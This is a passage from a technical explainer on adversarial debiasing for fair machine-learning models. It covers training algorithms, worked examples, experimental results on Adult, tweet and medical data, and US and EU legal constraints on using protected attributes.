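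Their method, H-SAL, has no adversary. A language model turns each question and answer into one list of numbers, **x**, and the author's profile into another. H-SAL calculates how the two lists vary together across all the examples and finds the 50 directions in **x** with the strongest connection to the profiles. If the columns of a matrix *U* hold these directions, the corrected representation is

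**x**′ = (*I* − *UU*ᵀ)**x**

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves **x** unchanged. The formula subtracts the part of **x** that lies along the 50 directions. A simple classifier then predicts helpfulness from what remains.

The researchers compared H-SAL with SAL, an earlier version that uses attribute labels. The table gives results for two of the four websites they tested, averaged over three language models. The gap is how much groups differ, in percentage points, in how often the classifier recognizes helpful and unhelpful answers. Each cell lists the gap with no correction, then with SAL, then with H-SAL.

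| Attribute of the answer's author | Stack Overflow | English |
|---|---|---|
| Type of display name | 4.9 / 2.0 / 1.3 | 9.9 / 9.1 / 6.2 |
| Gender | 0.3 / 0.8 / 1.5 | 9.9 / 9.8 / 9.5 |
| Country | 11.5 / 3.4 / 2.0 | 10.1 / 9.8 / 9.4 |
| Reputation on the site | 8.6 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 9.8 / 4.9 / 4.9 |
| Engagement with the site | 7.7 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 9.6 / 3.6 / 6.5 |

H-SAL often did as well as SAL, the method with labels, but it barely helped with gender or country on the English site. It also lowered accuracy more, by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points across the four sites, while SAL never lowered it by more than 1.3. Those losses are larger than they look, because guessing would already get 50% right. In the worst case, the country test on the Mathematics site, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%, a loss of more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

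H-SAL may have succeeded partly because it removed more directions than SAL did. But removing 50 random directions changed little, so the profiles supplied useful information. The gender results are less certain because the researchers inferred gender by matching display names to a list of baby names from England and Wales.

If profiles reveal expertise, H-SAL may also remove legitimate evidence that an answer is good. One profile in the data, for example, belonged to an IT director who had answered a programming question. H-SAL will miss any attribute that affects how people write but not how they describe themselves.

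In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used other recorded attributes as stand-ins for protected ones. Their models predicted features of faces in photographs, such as whether a person was smiling. For each model, they looked for the other features, such as a big nose, that made the most difference to its accuracy, and chose several that were statistically independent of one another. They then trained the network to distinguish between all the combinations of these features and the feature it was meant to predict. This can reduce bias by sex or age only if the chosen features are correlated with sex or age.

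They also describe two earlier approaches. One concentrates training on identifiable kinds of cases where the model makes many errors. The other trains one network to be as biased as possible and a second to focus on the examples that contradict the first network's bias.

Developers who use methods like these still need protected-attribute labels for testing. Shao et al. and Majumdar et al. withheld the protected attributes from their debiasing methods but used them to measure the results.

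### Biased outcome labels

An adversary for equalized odds also needs each person's true outcome, but in practice it receives the recorded outcome. In the earlier example, 500 of the 1,000 people in each group do good work, but managers recorded all 500 in group 1 as good workers and only 200 of the 500 in group 2.

Suppose a predictor identifies the good workers perfectly. It selects 500 people from each group, including the 300 in group 2 whom the managers overlooked. The adversary receives the managers' record and the prediction for each person. Anyone the predictor selected but the managers recorded as a poor worker must be in group 2. The adversary's lowest possible average loss is 0.64 with the records alone and 0.56 with both the records and the predictions. Training penalizes this difference as unfairness, which pushes the predictor to stop selecting those 300 people.

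A predictor that copies the managers' records leaves the adversary's best loss at 0.64, because its output gives the adversary no information beyond those records. Training therefore favors the predictor that repeats the managers' bias over the accurate one. The predictor's own loss also favors the biased predictor, because it measures error against the same records.

The adversary wrongly penalizes the accurate predictor because the managers' errors differ by group. If the managers had overlooked 300 good workers in each group, the accurate predictor would reveal nothing about group membership. More records from the same managers would not fix this, but a better measure of the outcome could. For example, reviewers could score work samples without knowing who produced them.

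### US law on treatment and impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, which can be unintentional. A policy with a disparate impact can be illegal only if it lacks an adequate justification. The complaint about Earnest's use of college default rates concerned disparate impact.

Whether people can sue over disparate impact depends on the statute. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims in employment (*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, 1971) and housing (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015), but it has never decided the question for ECOA. Where such claims are possible, a company can use adversarial debiasing to look for a less harmful model, and a plaintiff could use it to argue that the company had such an alternative.

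The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 also restricts how employers may correct disparities. It forbids them to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that passes men at 70 points and women at 65 violates this ban, even if the two cutoffs produce equal selection rates.

The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact claims. Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue under the employment and housing laws. But it directs agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*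 describes. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.)

The CFPB followed in April 2026 with a lending rule that removes the "effects test" for discrimination from Regulation B, which had recognized it since 1977. Under that test, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The new rule also states that ECOA does not provide for the test. It took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

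The CFPB argued that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics but, unlike the employment and housing laws, does not mention effects. Opponents replied that, according to a 1976 Senate report, courts and agencies could consider the effects of lenders' practices, and that a federal appeals court had accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments were against the change.

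The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. That month, seven agencies withdrew guidance that had encouraged lenders to set up special credit programs for underserved communities, according to Volkova (2026) in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*. The CFPB's rule bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for such programs.

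The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the rule on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

State laws still apply. In September 2026 the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They wrote that civil rights laws cover both intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite those laws. They also named data collection as one way organizations can make sure their practices are fair. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it signals that these states intend to keep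 enforcing their existing laws. A national lender could therefore face a claim in Massachusetts over a model that the CFPB would no longer challenge.

### Using the attribute in training and at decision time

The legal risk is greatest when a system uses a protected attribute to decide about an individual. A lender with a different cutoff for each race treats otherwise identical applicants differently, and so does a predictor that takes race as an input, even if the developer included it to make the results fairer. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial example, the model used group membership as an input to remove that membership's influence while keeping its only useful evidence, so avoiding the legal risk can make predictions less accurate.

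A developer can instead give the attribute only to the adversary and discard the adversary after training. The attribute then affects the predictor's weights, but the predictor never receives an applicant's race, so two applicants who differ only in race get the same score. Whether this makes the method lawful is an open question.

The argument that it is lawful starts from that equal treatment. Companies routinely choose among neutral policies, and disparate-impact law has long given them a reason to consider how each one affects different groups. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) offers some support. The Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had broken the law by throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. But the majority added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity,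 and adversarial training also happens before anyone applies.

The opposing argument is that the developer chose the predictor's weights because of their effect on racial groups. The CFPB objected to disparate-impact liability partly because it might lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when developing policies, which the agency considers contrary to ECOA's purposes. It also warned that balancing outcomes by race could violate the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. Under its new rule, neutral criteria are still illegal if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. A debiased predictor might fit that description if its hidden layers learned to infer applicants' race in order to equalize outcomes.

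Opponents of the rule answered that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders considering protected characteristics to avoid liability. Some added that credit applicants, unlike college applicants, do not compete for a fixed number of places, so approving more people from one group need not disadvantage another.

The 1991 ban raises a similar dispute in hiring. A developer can argue that adversarial training creates a new test without altering anyone's results on it. A critic can reply that rebuilding a test because its results differ by race also alters those results, particularly if the employer then rescores people who have already taken it.

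Training seems easiest to defend as lawful when it reduces the weight on a proxy that does little to predict the outcome. It seems hardest to defend when the developer aims for equal selection rates and the predictor reaches them by reconstructing race from other inputs. A developer who wants to rely on the distinction between training and decisions should therefore examine what the predictor has learned as well as its inputs.

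Even checking for disparities is legally uncertain for US lenders. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still infer applicants' race to assess their own compliance, partly because other laws still impose disparate-impact liability. The agency declined to confirm this, but did not ban the practice. It said such advice would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over most of those other laws.

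### The EU's permission to process sensitive data

EU data-protection law forbids organizations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, in its original 2024 version, makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, when processing this data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary data-protection rules cover them.

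The exception applies only if the provider cannot do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data. The provider must secure the data, limit its reuse, control access to it and not share it with other parties. It must also document why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

A provider can delete the protected-attribute labels after training with an adversary, since the finished predictor does not need them. But it can't use deleted labels to retest the predictor later. The exception also covers only data processing, so the EU's equality laws still determine whether a provider may treat people differently when making a decision.

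In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and delayed its rules for high-risk systems. Parliament approved the changes in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives standalone high-risk systems another 16 months, until December 2, 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. The requirements for data governance and human oversight remain. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly bought itself time.

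The original exception for correcting bias is part of the requirements for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving it to a separate article that would also cover other AI systems and the organizations that deploy them. Developers should check the amended text to see who may use the exception and from what date.

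## Training a predictor against an adversary

Once a developer has chosen a criterion and found enough labels, they can train the two models together. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 is still a common starting point.

### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle thousands of times, each time on a small batch of people:

1. The predictor computes a score for each person.
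2. The adversary turns each score into a probability that the person belongs to group 1. For equalized odds it also receives the true outcome.
3. The program adjusts the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss.
4. The program adjusts the predictor's weights using a rule with three terms.

The rule uses two gradients, and both describe the effect of changing the predictor's weights. Call the gradient of the predictor's own loss *g* and the gradient of the adversary's loss *h*. The predictor's weights affect the adversary's loss because they determine the scores that the adversary receives. At each step, the program multiplies the following expression by a small step size and subtracts the result from the predictor's weights:

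*g* − proj(*g*) − α*h*

The first term alone would be ordinary training. The second, the projection, is the part of *g* that lies along *h*:

proj(*g*) = (*g*·*h* / *h*·*h*) *h*

The dot means multiplying the matching slopes and adding the results. The third term raises the adversary's loss, and the developer sets the term's strength with α.

Suppose the predictor has only two weights, with *g* = (3, 4) and *h* = (2, 0), α is 0.5, and the step size is 0.01. Without the projection, the expression is (3, 4) − (1, 0) = (2, 4). Subtracting a hundredth of that from the weights lowers the predictor's loss by about 0.22, but it also lowers the adversary's loss by about 0.04, making the group easier to guess despite the third term. The projection is (3, 0), and including it gives (−1, 4). The predictor's loss then falls by only about 0.13, but the adversary's loss rises by about 0.02.

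With the projection, a small step changes the adversary's loss by the step size times α times *h*·*h*, whatever *g* is, and that amount is never negative. If α is zero, the rule only avoids lowering the adversary's loss, and Zhang and colleagues expected random variation between batches to lower it anyway. If α is too large, the predictor gets worse at its own task. In the example, any α above about 2.7 raises the predictor's loss.

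When *g* and *h* point in opposite directions, an ordinary step would raise the adversary's loss, but the projection removes that benefit too. The rule is also exact only for small, plain gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients, so the actual steps could differ from those the rule specifies.

Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, compared training with and without the projection on the Adult data and on altered versions of it in which income was more strongly correlated with sex. The projection always brought the two groups' selection rates closer together. Their adversary's loss also included a direct penalty for the gap in average scores, so the comparison did not test the original algorithm alone. Many later methods omit the projection and subtract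 a multiple of the adversary's loss from the predictor's. *FairITR* (2026), a method for choosing treatments for individuals, does this with a separate Adam optimizer for each model.

### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that fooling the best possible adversary guarantees the chosen criterion. Their proof uses the entropy of group membership, which is the lowest average cross-entropy anyone can reach by knowing only how common each group is. For sex in the Adult test set, this entropy is 0.636.

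Seeing the predictor's decisions can help the adversary guess sex. Without debiasing, women made up 14% of the people whom Zhang and colleagues' model marked as high earners and 38% of the rest. An adversary that used those two percentages would have an average loss of 0.613, compared with 0.636 without the decisions. A basic result of information theory is that extra information always lowers the best achievable loss unless it is independent of what the adversary is guessing. So if even the best adversary stays at 0.636 when it sees the decisions, they must be independent of sex, which is demographic parity. The argument for equalized odds is the same, except that the adversary also has the true outcome, with or without the decisions.

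The guarantee applies only when the adversary does no better than chance. In this example, the model selected 25% of the men and 8% of the women, yet that 17-point gap lowered the adversary's best loss by only 0.023. A developer who sees a loss close to chance should still measure the gap in selection rates directly.

A separate proof addresses whether training will reach this point. It assumes that the adversary's loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the adversary's weights, so moving downhill leads to the lowest point, and concave (dome-shaped) in the predictor's weights. It also assumes that the predictor can give everyone the same score, that the adversary can make predictions without using the score, and that both models eventually converge.

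Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that most uses of neural networks violate the assumptions about shape. The concavity assumption fails even when both models are logistic regressions, which are among the simplest classifiers. Neural networks may also never converge, and an adversary that has converged may not be the best possible one. Celis and Keswani proved limits on training time, but in their setup the updates to both models increase the same function, so the proof does not cover two models with opposed goals.

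The type of adversary also matters. Zhang and colleagues showed that a linear adversary can guarantee only that no linear relationship remains. Suppose everyone in group 1 scores 0.5, while half of group 2 scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The averages are equal, so a linear adversary can do no better than chance. But a lender with a cutoff of 0.6 would approve nobody in group 1 and half of group 2.

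### The Adult experiment

In their test on the Adult data, Zhang and colleagues aimed for equalized odds between women and men. Their predictor was a logistic regression that used every column except a census weight, so its inputs included each person's sex.

The adversary was almost as simple. It first pushed scores above 0.5 toward 1 and scores below 0.5 toward 0. At one setting, 0.6 becomes 0.98 and 0.4 becomes 0.02. This let the adversary work from something close to the yes-or-no decision while still passing back a usable gradient. It then used the adjusted score and the person's true outcome to predict their sex.

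The researchers trained the model once with the adversary and once without it. The table gives their test-set counts and rates calculated from them.

| | Women, no adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, no adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners identified | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| High earners missed | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| Others wrongly marked as high earners | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
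| Others correctly marked | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Precision | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Wrong decisions | 7.1% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 17.9% |

The method worked by the measure it was designed for. It nearly closed the gap in true positive rates and cut the gap in false positive rates from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5.

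However, the model identified only two more high-earning women and missed 222 more high-earning men, which is leveling down. It also wrongly marked 193 more women and 164 fewer men as high earners.

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.0% to 84.5%, but 191 of the debiased model's 249 additional mistakes were about women, who made up only a third of the test set. Nearly half of the women it marked as high earners were not, compared with about a quarter before debiasing. If a lender used these predictions to approve loans, many of the additional women approved would be unable to afford the repayments.

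The remaining gaps were not statistically significant (p = 0.62 for true positive rates and p = 0.25 for false positive rates), but the rates may still differ. The test set included only 590 high-earning women, so the results are compatible with a true positive rate about 5 points higher for men. The results with the adversary also come from a single training run, so they don't show how much the rates would vary between runs.

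### Why training goes wrong

Training needed some adjustment to produce these results. At first, it often got stuck in local minima, settings of the weights where any small change increases the loss even though much better settings exist. The resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds.

The adversary's design may have contributed to this drift. The published formula always multiplies the true outcome by the sharpened score or by a term containing that score. When the score is near 0, the adversary cannot use the outcome, so for people with low scores it works much like an adversary for demographic parity.

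To fix this, Zhang and colleagues increased α during training, setting it to the square root of the number of steps so far. They also shrank the predictor's step size in inverse proportion to the number of steps, to keep the weights from diverging (growing without limit). By step 10,000, α is 100 and the step size is one ten-thousandth of its initial value. Early updates therefore mostly serve the predictor's own task, while later ones get ever smaller and mostly serve fairness. The researchers still called the method "often touchy" and warned that poor settings quickly make it diverge.

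Celis and Keswani did the opposite and reduced α over time. Accuracy and fairness barely changed across the ten rates of decrease they tried. The projection and the direct penalty in their version may have produced most of the debiasing, so their result is weak evidence that α is unimportant in other versions.

Training is difficult partly because the adversary provides a faint signal. On the Adult test set, an adversary given only the true outcomes could reach a loss of 0.611. Adding the original model's decisions would lower that to 0.604, so the entire disparity in error rates changes the loss by less than 0.01. The loss can easily vary more than that from one batch to the next.

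Fairlearn's guide describes two more problems, mode collapse and vanishing gradients. In mode collapse, the predictor gives everyone the same answer. When Celis and Keswani ran an existing implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method on their altered Adult data, it predicted that nobody was a high earner in the three versions where income was most strongly correlated with sex. The gradient vanishes if the adversary guesses almost everyone's group correctly and confidently. Small changes to the predictor's scores then hardly affect the adversary's loss, so the predictor gets little indication of how to improve.

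The guide's example shows how hard the tuning can be. In the Adult data, about 89% of women and 70% of men are low earners. With default settings, the model marked 98% of women and 48% of men as low earners. After the developers added a growing α and a shrinking step size, it marked 74% of women and 87% of men as low earners. The gap narrowed from 49 points to 13 but reversed direction.

Results also vary widely between runs. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports an average gap in selection rates of 16.3 percentage points for adversarial debiasing on the Adult data, with a standard deviation of 7.5, compared with about 1 for a direct penalty on the gap. In *FFB*, a benchmark of 45,079 experiments, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found that increasing the weight on fairness usually made the other methods fairer, but that adversarial debiasing was hard to control this way.

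Developers have a few inexpensive ways to make training steadier:

- The documentation for AllenNLP's *adversarial bias mitigator*, a tool for language models, recommends small step sizes for both models and small initial weights for the adversary. It also recommends a higher learning rate for the adversary than for the predictor, so that the adversary can keep up.
- *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) trains each model separately before setting them against each other, and then adjusts the adversary's weight automatically.
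- The *FFB* researchers got steadier fairness results by reducing the learning rate in stages and stopping once it was very low.

Another option is to supplement the adversary with a direct penalty, which works even if the adversary fails. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) penalizes any difference between two groups' average prices, because a retailer whose training fails to converge could break fairness regulations. *FairITR* similarly adds a penalty on covariance, a measure of linear association. Such penalties do not detect differences between groups with the same average.

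### Diverse adversaries

Another approach is to train the predictor against several adversaries at once, since one may detect a pattern that another misses. But adversaries with the same design and training data tend to find the same patterns, even when they start from different random weights.

*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) adds a penalty that pushes the adversaries to rely on different evidence about the group. Each adversary computes its own internal numbers from the predictor's representation, and the penalty grows with the overlap between each pair's numbers.

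The researchers tested this on tweets. The predictor classified each tweet as happy or sad, and the protected attribute was whether the tweet's language resembled African American English or Standard American English. The researchers skewed the training data so that 80% of the tweets resembling African American English were happy and 80% of the others were sad. The test data had no such imbalance. The table gives averages over ten runs, with standard deviations in parentheses. The true negative rate is 100% minus the false positive rate.

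| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Gap in true positive rates (points) | Gap in true negative rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6 (0.1) | 31.8 (0.3) | 48.4 (0.3) |
| One adversary | 74.3 (0.4) | 13.0 (3.8) | 28.6 (3.6) |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1 (1.0) | 12.0 (3.5) | 31.8 (3.2) |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 (0.3) | 8.4 (1.8) | 24.7 (2.1) |

Three ordinary adversaries did no better overall than one. Making them diverse cut the gap in true positive rates by about a third compared with a single adversary, and halved its variation between runs. Using five or eight adversaries instead of three helped little more. Even so, the remaining gap in true negative rates was large.

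Accuracy rose here, unlike in the Adult experiment, because the researchers had added a correlation between dialect and mood to the training data that was absent from the balanced test set. A model that used dialect to guess mood did well in training and badly on the test. In the Adult data, sex and income were correlated to the same degree in the training and test sets, so removing that correlation from the predictions made them less accurate.

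Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, returned to the tweets and also tried giving the adversary separate layers for each true outcome. They ran each setting five times and picked the fairest one that lost no more than 5 points of accuracy on separate data. With one ordinary adversary, test accuracy averaged 68.1% with a standard deviation of 10.1. Those figures would fit four runs at about 72.6% and one that fell to chance, 50%. The standard deviation was only 0.5 both with diverse adversaries and with a single adversary that had outcome-specific layers.

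Allowing a loss of 10 points brought the instability back. Accuracy with diverse adversaries averaged 64.1% with a standard deviation of 12.9, so two of the five runs may have collapsed. The outcome-specific layers did better, averaging 67.4% with a standard deviation of 1.2.

Giving the adversary the true outcome as an extra input, as Zhang and colleagues did, made little difference. Accuracy was just as unstable, and fairness improved by less than a point. Some of the new designs' benefit may come from their larger size, because a single adversary with nearly four times as many weights was much more stable than the ordinary one.

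The improvements were smaller on a second task, predicting people's occupations from short biographies. The researchers measured fairness as 100 minus a combined gap in true positive rates. The score was 55.5 without an adversary, 62.0 with an ordinary one, 62.6 with diverse adversaries and 63.7 with outcome-specific layers. Since results varied by 2 or 3 points between runs, the differences among the three adversarial methods could be due to chance.

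### Choosing α on validation data

A developer can't copy α from another project, because the right value depends on the sizes of the two gradients. *When Popularity Fails* (2026), which concerns a recommendation system, reports the best results at an α of 0.001. At 0.01 both accuracy and fairness were worse, and at 0.1 training became unstable. In the 2021 tweet experiments, the best value was about 0.8, and the model became more biased above about 16.

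Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* that the predictor ignores the adversary if α is too low, and can satisfy the fairness goal with useless answers, such as coin flips, if α is too high. The developer needs to find a value in between by training models with different values and comparing them on validation data (labeled examples kept out of both training and the final test).

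The search should cover a wide range of powers of ten, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, because the right scale is unknown. In their 2022 experiments, Han and colleagues searched from 0.001 to 1,000. Each value also needs several runs with different random starting weights, or one lucky run could decide the choice.

The developer then needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) picks the model with the smallest fairness gaps among those that keep at least 95% of the ordinary model's validation accuracy. On the Adult data, where the ordinary model was 86.0% accurate, the minimum would be 81.7%.

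The minimum accuracy must be high enough to exclude trivial models. A model that labels nobody a high earner is 76.4% accurate on the Adult test set and has no gap between groups in selection rates or error rates. A rule that allowed accuracy to fall by 10 percentage points would accept any model above 76.0%, so this trivial model could qualify and rank as the fairest.

Another rule measures a model's distance from perfect accuracy and fairness. A model with 80% accuracy and a fairness score of 60 out of 100 falls short by 20 and 40 points, so its distance is √(20² + 40²), or about 45. This rule avoids setting an arbitrary minimum, but it gives a point of accuracy and a point of fairness equal weight, which many developers would not do.

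The selection rule can even change which method looks best. In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) applied seven selection rules to four debiasing methods and compared the chosen models by their distance from perfection on test data. Each method came first under at least one rule. The adversary with outcome-specific layers had the smallest distance, 36.9, when the researchers selected by distance. When they selected for fairness alone, it came third, with a distance of 62.1. A developer should therefore fix the rule before looking at any results.

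Trying many values also makes the best result less reliable, because chance affects each measured gap and the smallest of a hundred is probably smaller than the true gap. In the 2022 tweet experiments, the model that combined diverse adversaries with outcome-specific layers was slightly less fair on the test data when the researchers allowed a 10-point loss of accuracy than when they allowed 5. The looser limit should have permitted a fairer model, but the one that looked fairest on the validation data was not the fairest on the test data.

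*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) addresses this by creating datasets used only for tuning. When labels are scarce, a developer can use cross-fitting instead. Sanford and colleagues split the labeled data into three parts, trained on two and made predictions for the third, and repeated this until every example had a prediction from a model that had not trained on it.

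None of these choices should depend on the final test data. Fairlearn's tuning example breaks this rule by using the test data to check whether training should stop early. The results never met the stopping condition, so the check did not affect the published figures. A developer who reuses the code should use validation data instead.

Careful tuning can also take a lot of computing time. In 2022, Han and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings on the tweets alone, with five runs each. The 540 runs took about 300 hours on graphics processors, even though each trained only a small network on top of a larger, fixed model.

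## Placing the adversary on outputs or on internal representations

An adversary can receive either the predictor's scores or its internal representation, the numbers from which it computes those scores. An adversary on the scores protects only those scores. If a lender debiases its repayment scores this way, a second model that reuses the hidden layers, for example to predict who would accept a higher interest rate, may still depend heavily on race. An adversary on the representation aims to protect any model that uses only that representation, including the second one. Wan and colleagues divide training-time methods in general in a similar way, into those that add a fairness measure to the training objective and those that refine the representation.

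### Gradient reversal step by step

A common way to train against an adversary on the representation is the gradient reversal layer of Ganin and colleagues. The predictor has two parts, an encoder that turns the input into the representation and output layers that turn the representation into a score. Each training step works like this:

1. The encoder computes the representation for a batch of people.
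2. The output layers use it to predict the outcome, and the adversary uses it to guess the group. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and passes the numbers on unchanged.
3. The program works backward from both losses, calculating how much each would change if each internal number rose slightly.
4. On the way back from the adversary, the reversal layer multiplies these slopes by −λ, where λ is the weight on fairness.
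5. The program adds the two sets of slopes and uses the totals to adjust the encoder. The output layers and the adversary each learn from their own loss as usual.

Suppose the slopes for one internal number are −0.3 for the predictor's loss and −0.5 for the adversary's, so raising the number would reduce both losses. With λ at 0.4, the reversal layer turns −0.5 into +0.2, and the total is −0.1. The encoder still raises the number, but only a third as strongly as it would without an adversary. With λ at 1, the total is +0.2, so the encoder lowers the number, which makes the group harder to guess but reduces accuracy. Without the sign flip, the encoder would make the group easier to guess.

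The reversal layer has no weights. Ganin and colleagues define it by two equations that they call incompatible, and no mathematical function satisfies both, because the layer's output equals its input but its slope is −1. The layer is convenient because it lets standard software train both models in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues' method has the same aim but calculates the two updates separately and adds the projection.

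In Ganin and colleagues' equations, λ also scales the adversary's steps, so a small λ makes the adversary learn slowly. Putting λ inside the reversal layer avoids this. Yesmin and Akter (2025), in *Toward Equitable Recovery*, define the layer this way in a model that predicts flood damage in Bangladesh while hiding which district an area belongs to. They tested it on only 17 areas, and their figures for the gap between regions are inconsistent, so the study doesn't show how well the design works.

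The adversary also has to be flexible enough to detect any pattern that the output layers could use. Ganin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee requires that the adversary be able to learn any function that the output layers can.

### LAFTR and later uses of the data

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) considers a company that sells data to other companies, which use it to make predictions. Some buyers may care only about accuracy, and others may want to discriminate. The seller can't control its buyers, but it can choose what to sell them. The paper's method, LAFTR, trains an encoder to produce representations that the seller can provide instead of the original records. The adversary stands in for a buyer who wants to discriminate. If even that buyer can barely tell the groups apart, a buyer who is indifferent to fairness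 cannot treat them very differently by accident.

LAFTR scores the adversary by adding the shares of each group that it identifies correctly and subtracting 1. McNamara and colleagues showed that the gap in selection rates for any yes-or-no classifier built on the representation can't exceed the best possible adversary's score. Madras and colleagues proved a similar bound for equalized odds. In their version, the adversary also receives the true outcome and is scored separately on people with and without that outcome. The sum of the best possible adversary's two scores limits the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates.

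The demographic parity bound holds for whatever a buyer decides to predict, because demographic parity doesn't involve the outcome. The equalized-odds bound holds only for the outcome used in training, so a representation that satisfies it for loan repayment may fail it for job performance.

An ideal adversary that receives only the predictor's decisions has the same effect as adding the gap in selection rates to the predictor's loss as a direct penalty, as Madras and colleagues point out. In the loan example, the first lender approved 45% of group 1 and 24% of group 2. An adversary can guess "group 1" for everyone approved and "group 2" for everyone rejected, which is right for 45% of group 1 and 76% of group 2. Its score is 0.45 + 0.76 − 1 = 0.21, the gap in selection rates.

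LAFTR's scoring gives both groups equal weight, regardless of their size. Cross-entropy weights each person equally, which can mislead the adversary when one group is much larger. On the Adult data, LAFTR was more accurate than a cross-entropy version at small parity gaps. Its advantage was less consistent at larger gaps, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

Their main experiment tested whether fairness carries over to new tasks. It used insurance claims and medical records from more than 60,000 patients, and the protected attribute was whether a patient was over 70. The researchers trained an encoder against an equalized-odds adversary, using an index of patients' risk of death as the outcome. A third network, the decoder, was trained to reconstruct the original records from the encoder's representation and the patient's age group. This kept the encoder from discarding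 information that later tasks might need. Because the decoder received the age group separately, the representation did not have to contain it.

The researchers then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its output for ten other tasks, each predicting whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular kind of condition. The table gives averages calculated from their results. The gap is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, so it can be as high as 2.

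| How the researchers trained the representation | Average gap on the ten new tasks | Tasks on which it was fairest |
|---|---|---|
| No separate representation, only the original records | 0.26 | 0 |
| No fairness goal | 0.24 | 1 |
| Direct fairness penalty | 0.23 | 1 |
| Adversary on outputs | 0.25 | 1 |
| LAFTR | 0.16 | 7 |

Debiasing the predictions of one outcome did almost nothing to debias predictions of the other ten. LAFTR did better than the output adversary on nine of the ten tasks and was only slightly less accurate than the other methods. But its gap of 0.16 is still large, and on one task the gap was 0.44. No theorem ruled out gaps this large, since these outcomes were not used in training. LAFTR's encoder also takes the protected attribute as an input, so the seller needs to know each new patient's age group to compute the representation.

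### Combining both placements

*FairITR* chooses among several treatments for each person, such as drugs or marketing emails, and aims to give each treatment to both groups at the same rate. It puts an adversary on the last hidden layer and a direct penalty on the outputs. In the experiments, the output has one to three numbers and the hidden layer has 32 or 64, which leaves more room to remove information about the group while keeping what is useful for choosing a treatment.

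In theory the adversary would be enough, but training may not reach the best possible solution, so the covariance penalty directly brings the groups' average outputs together.

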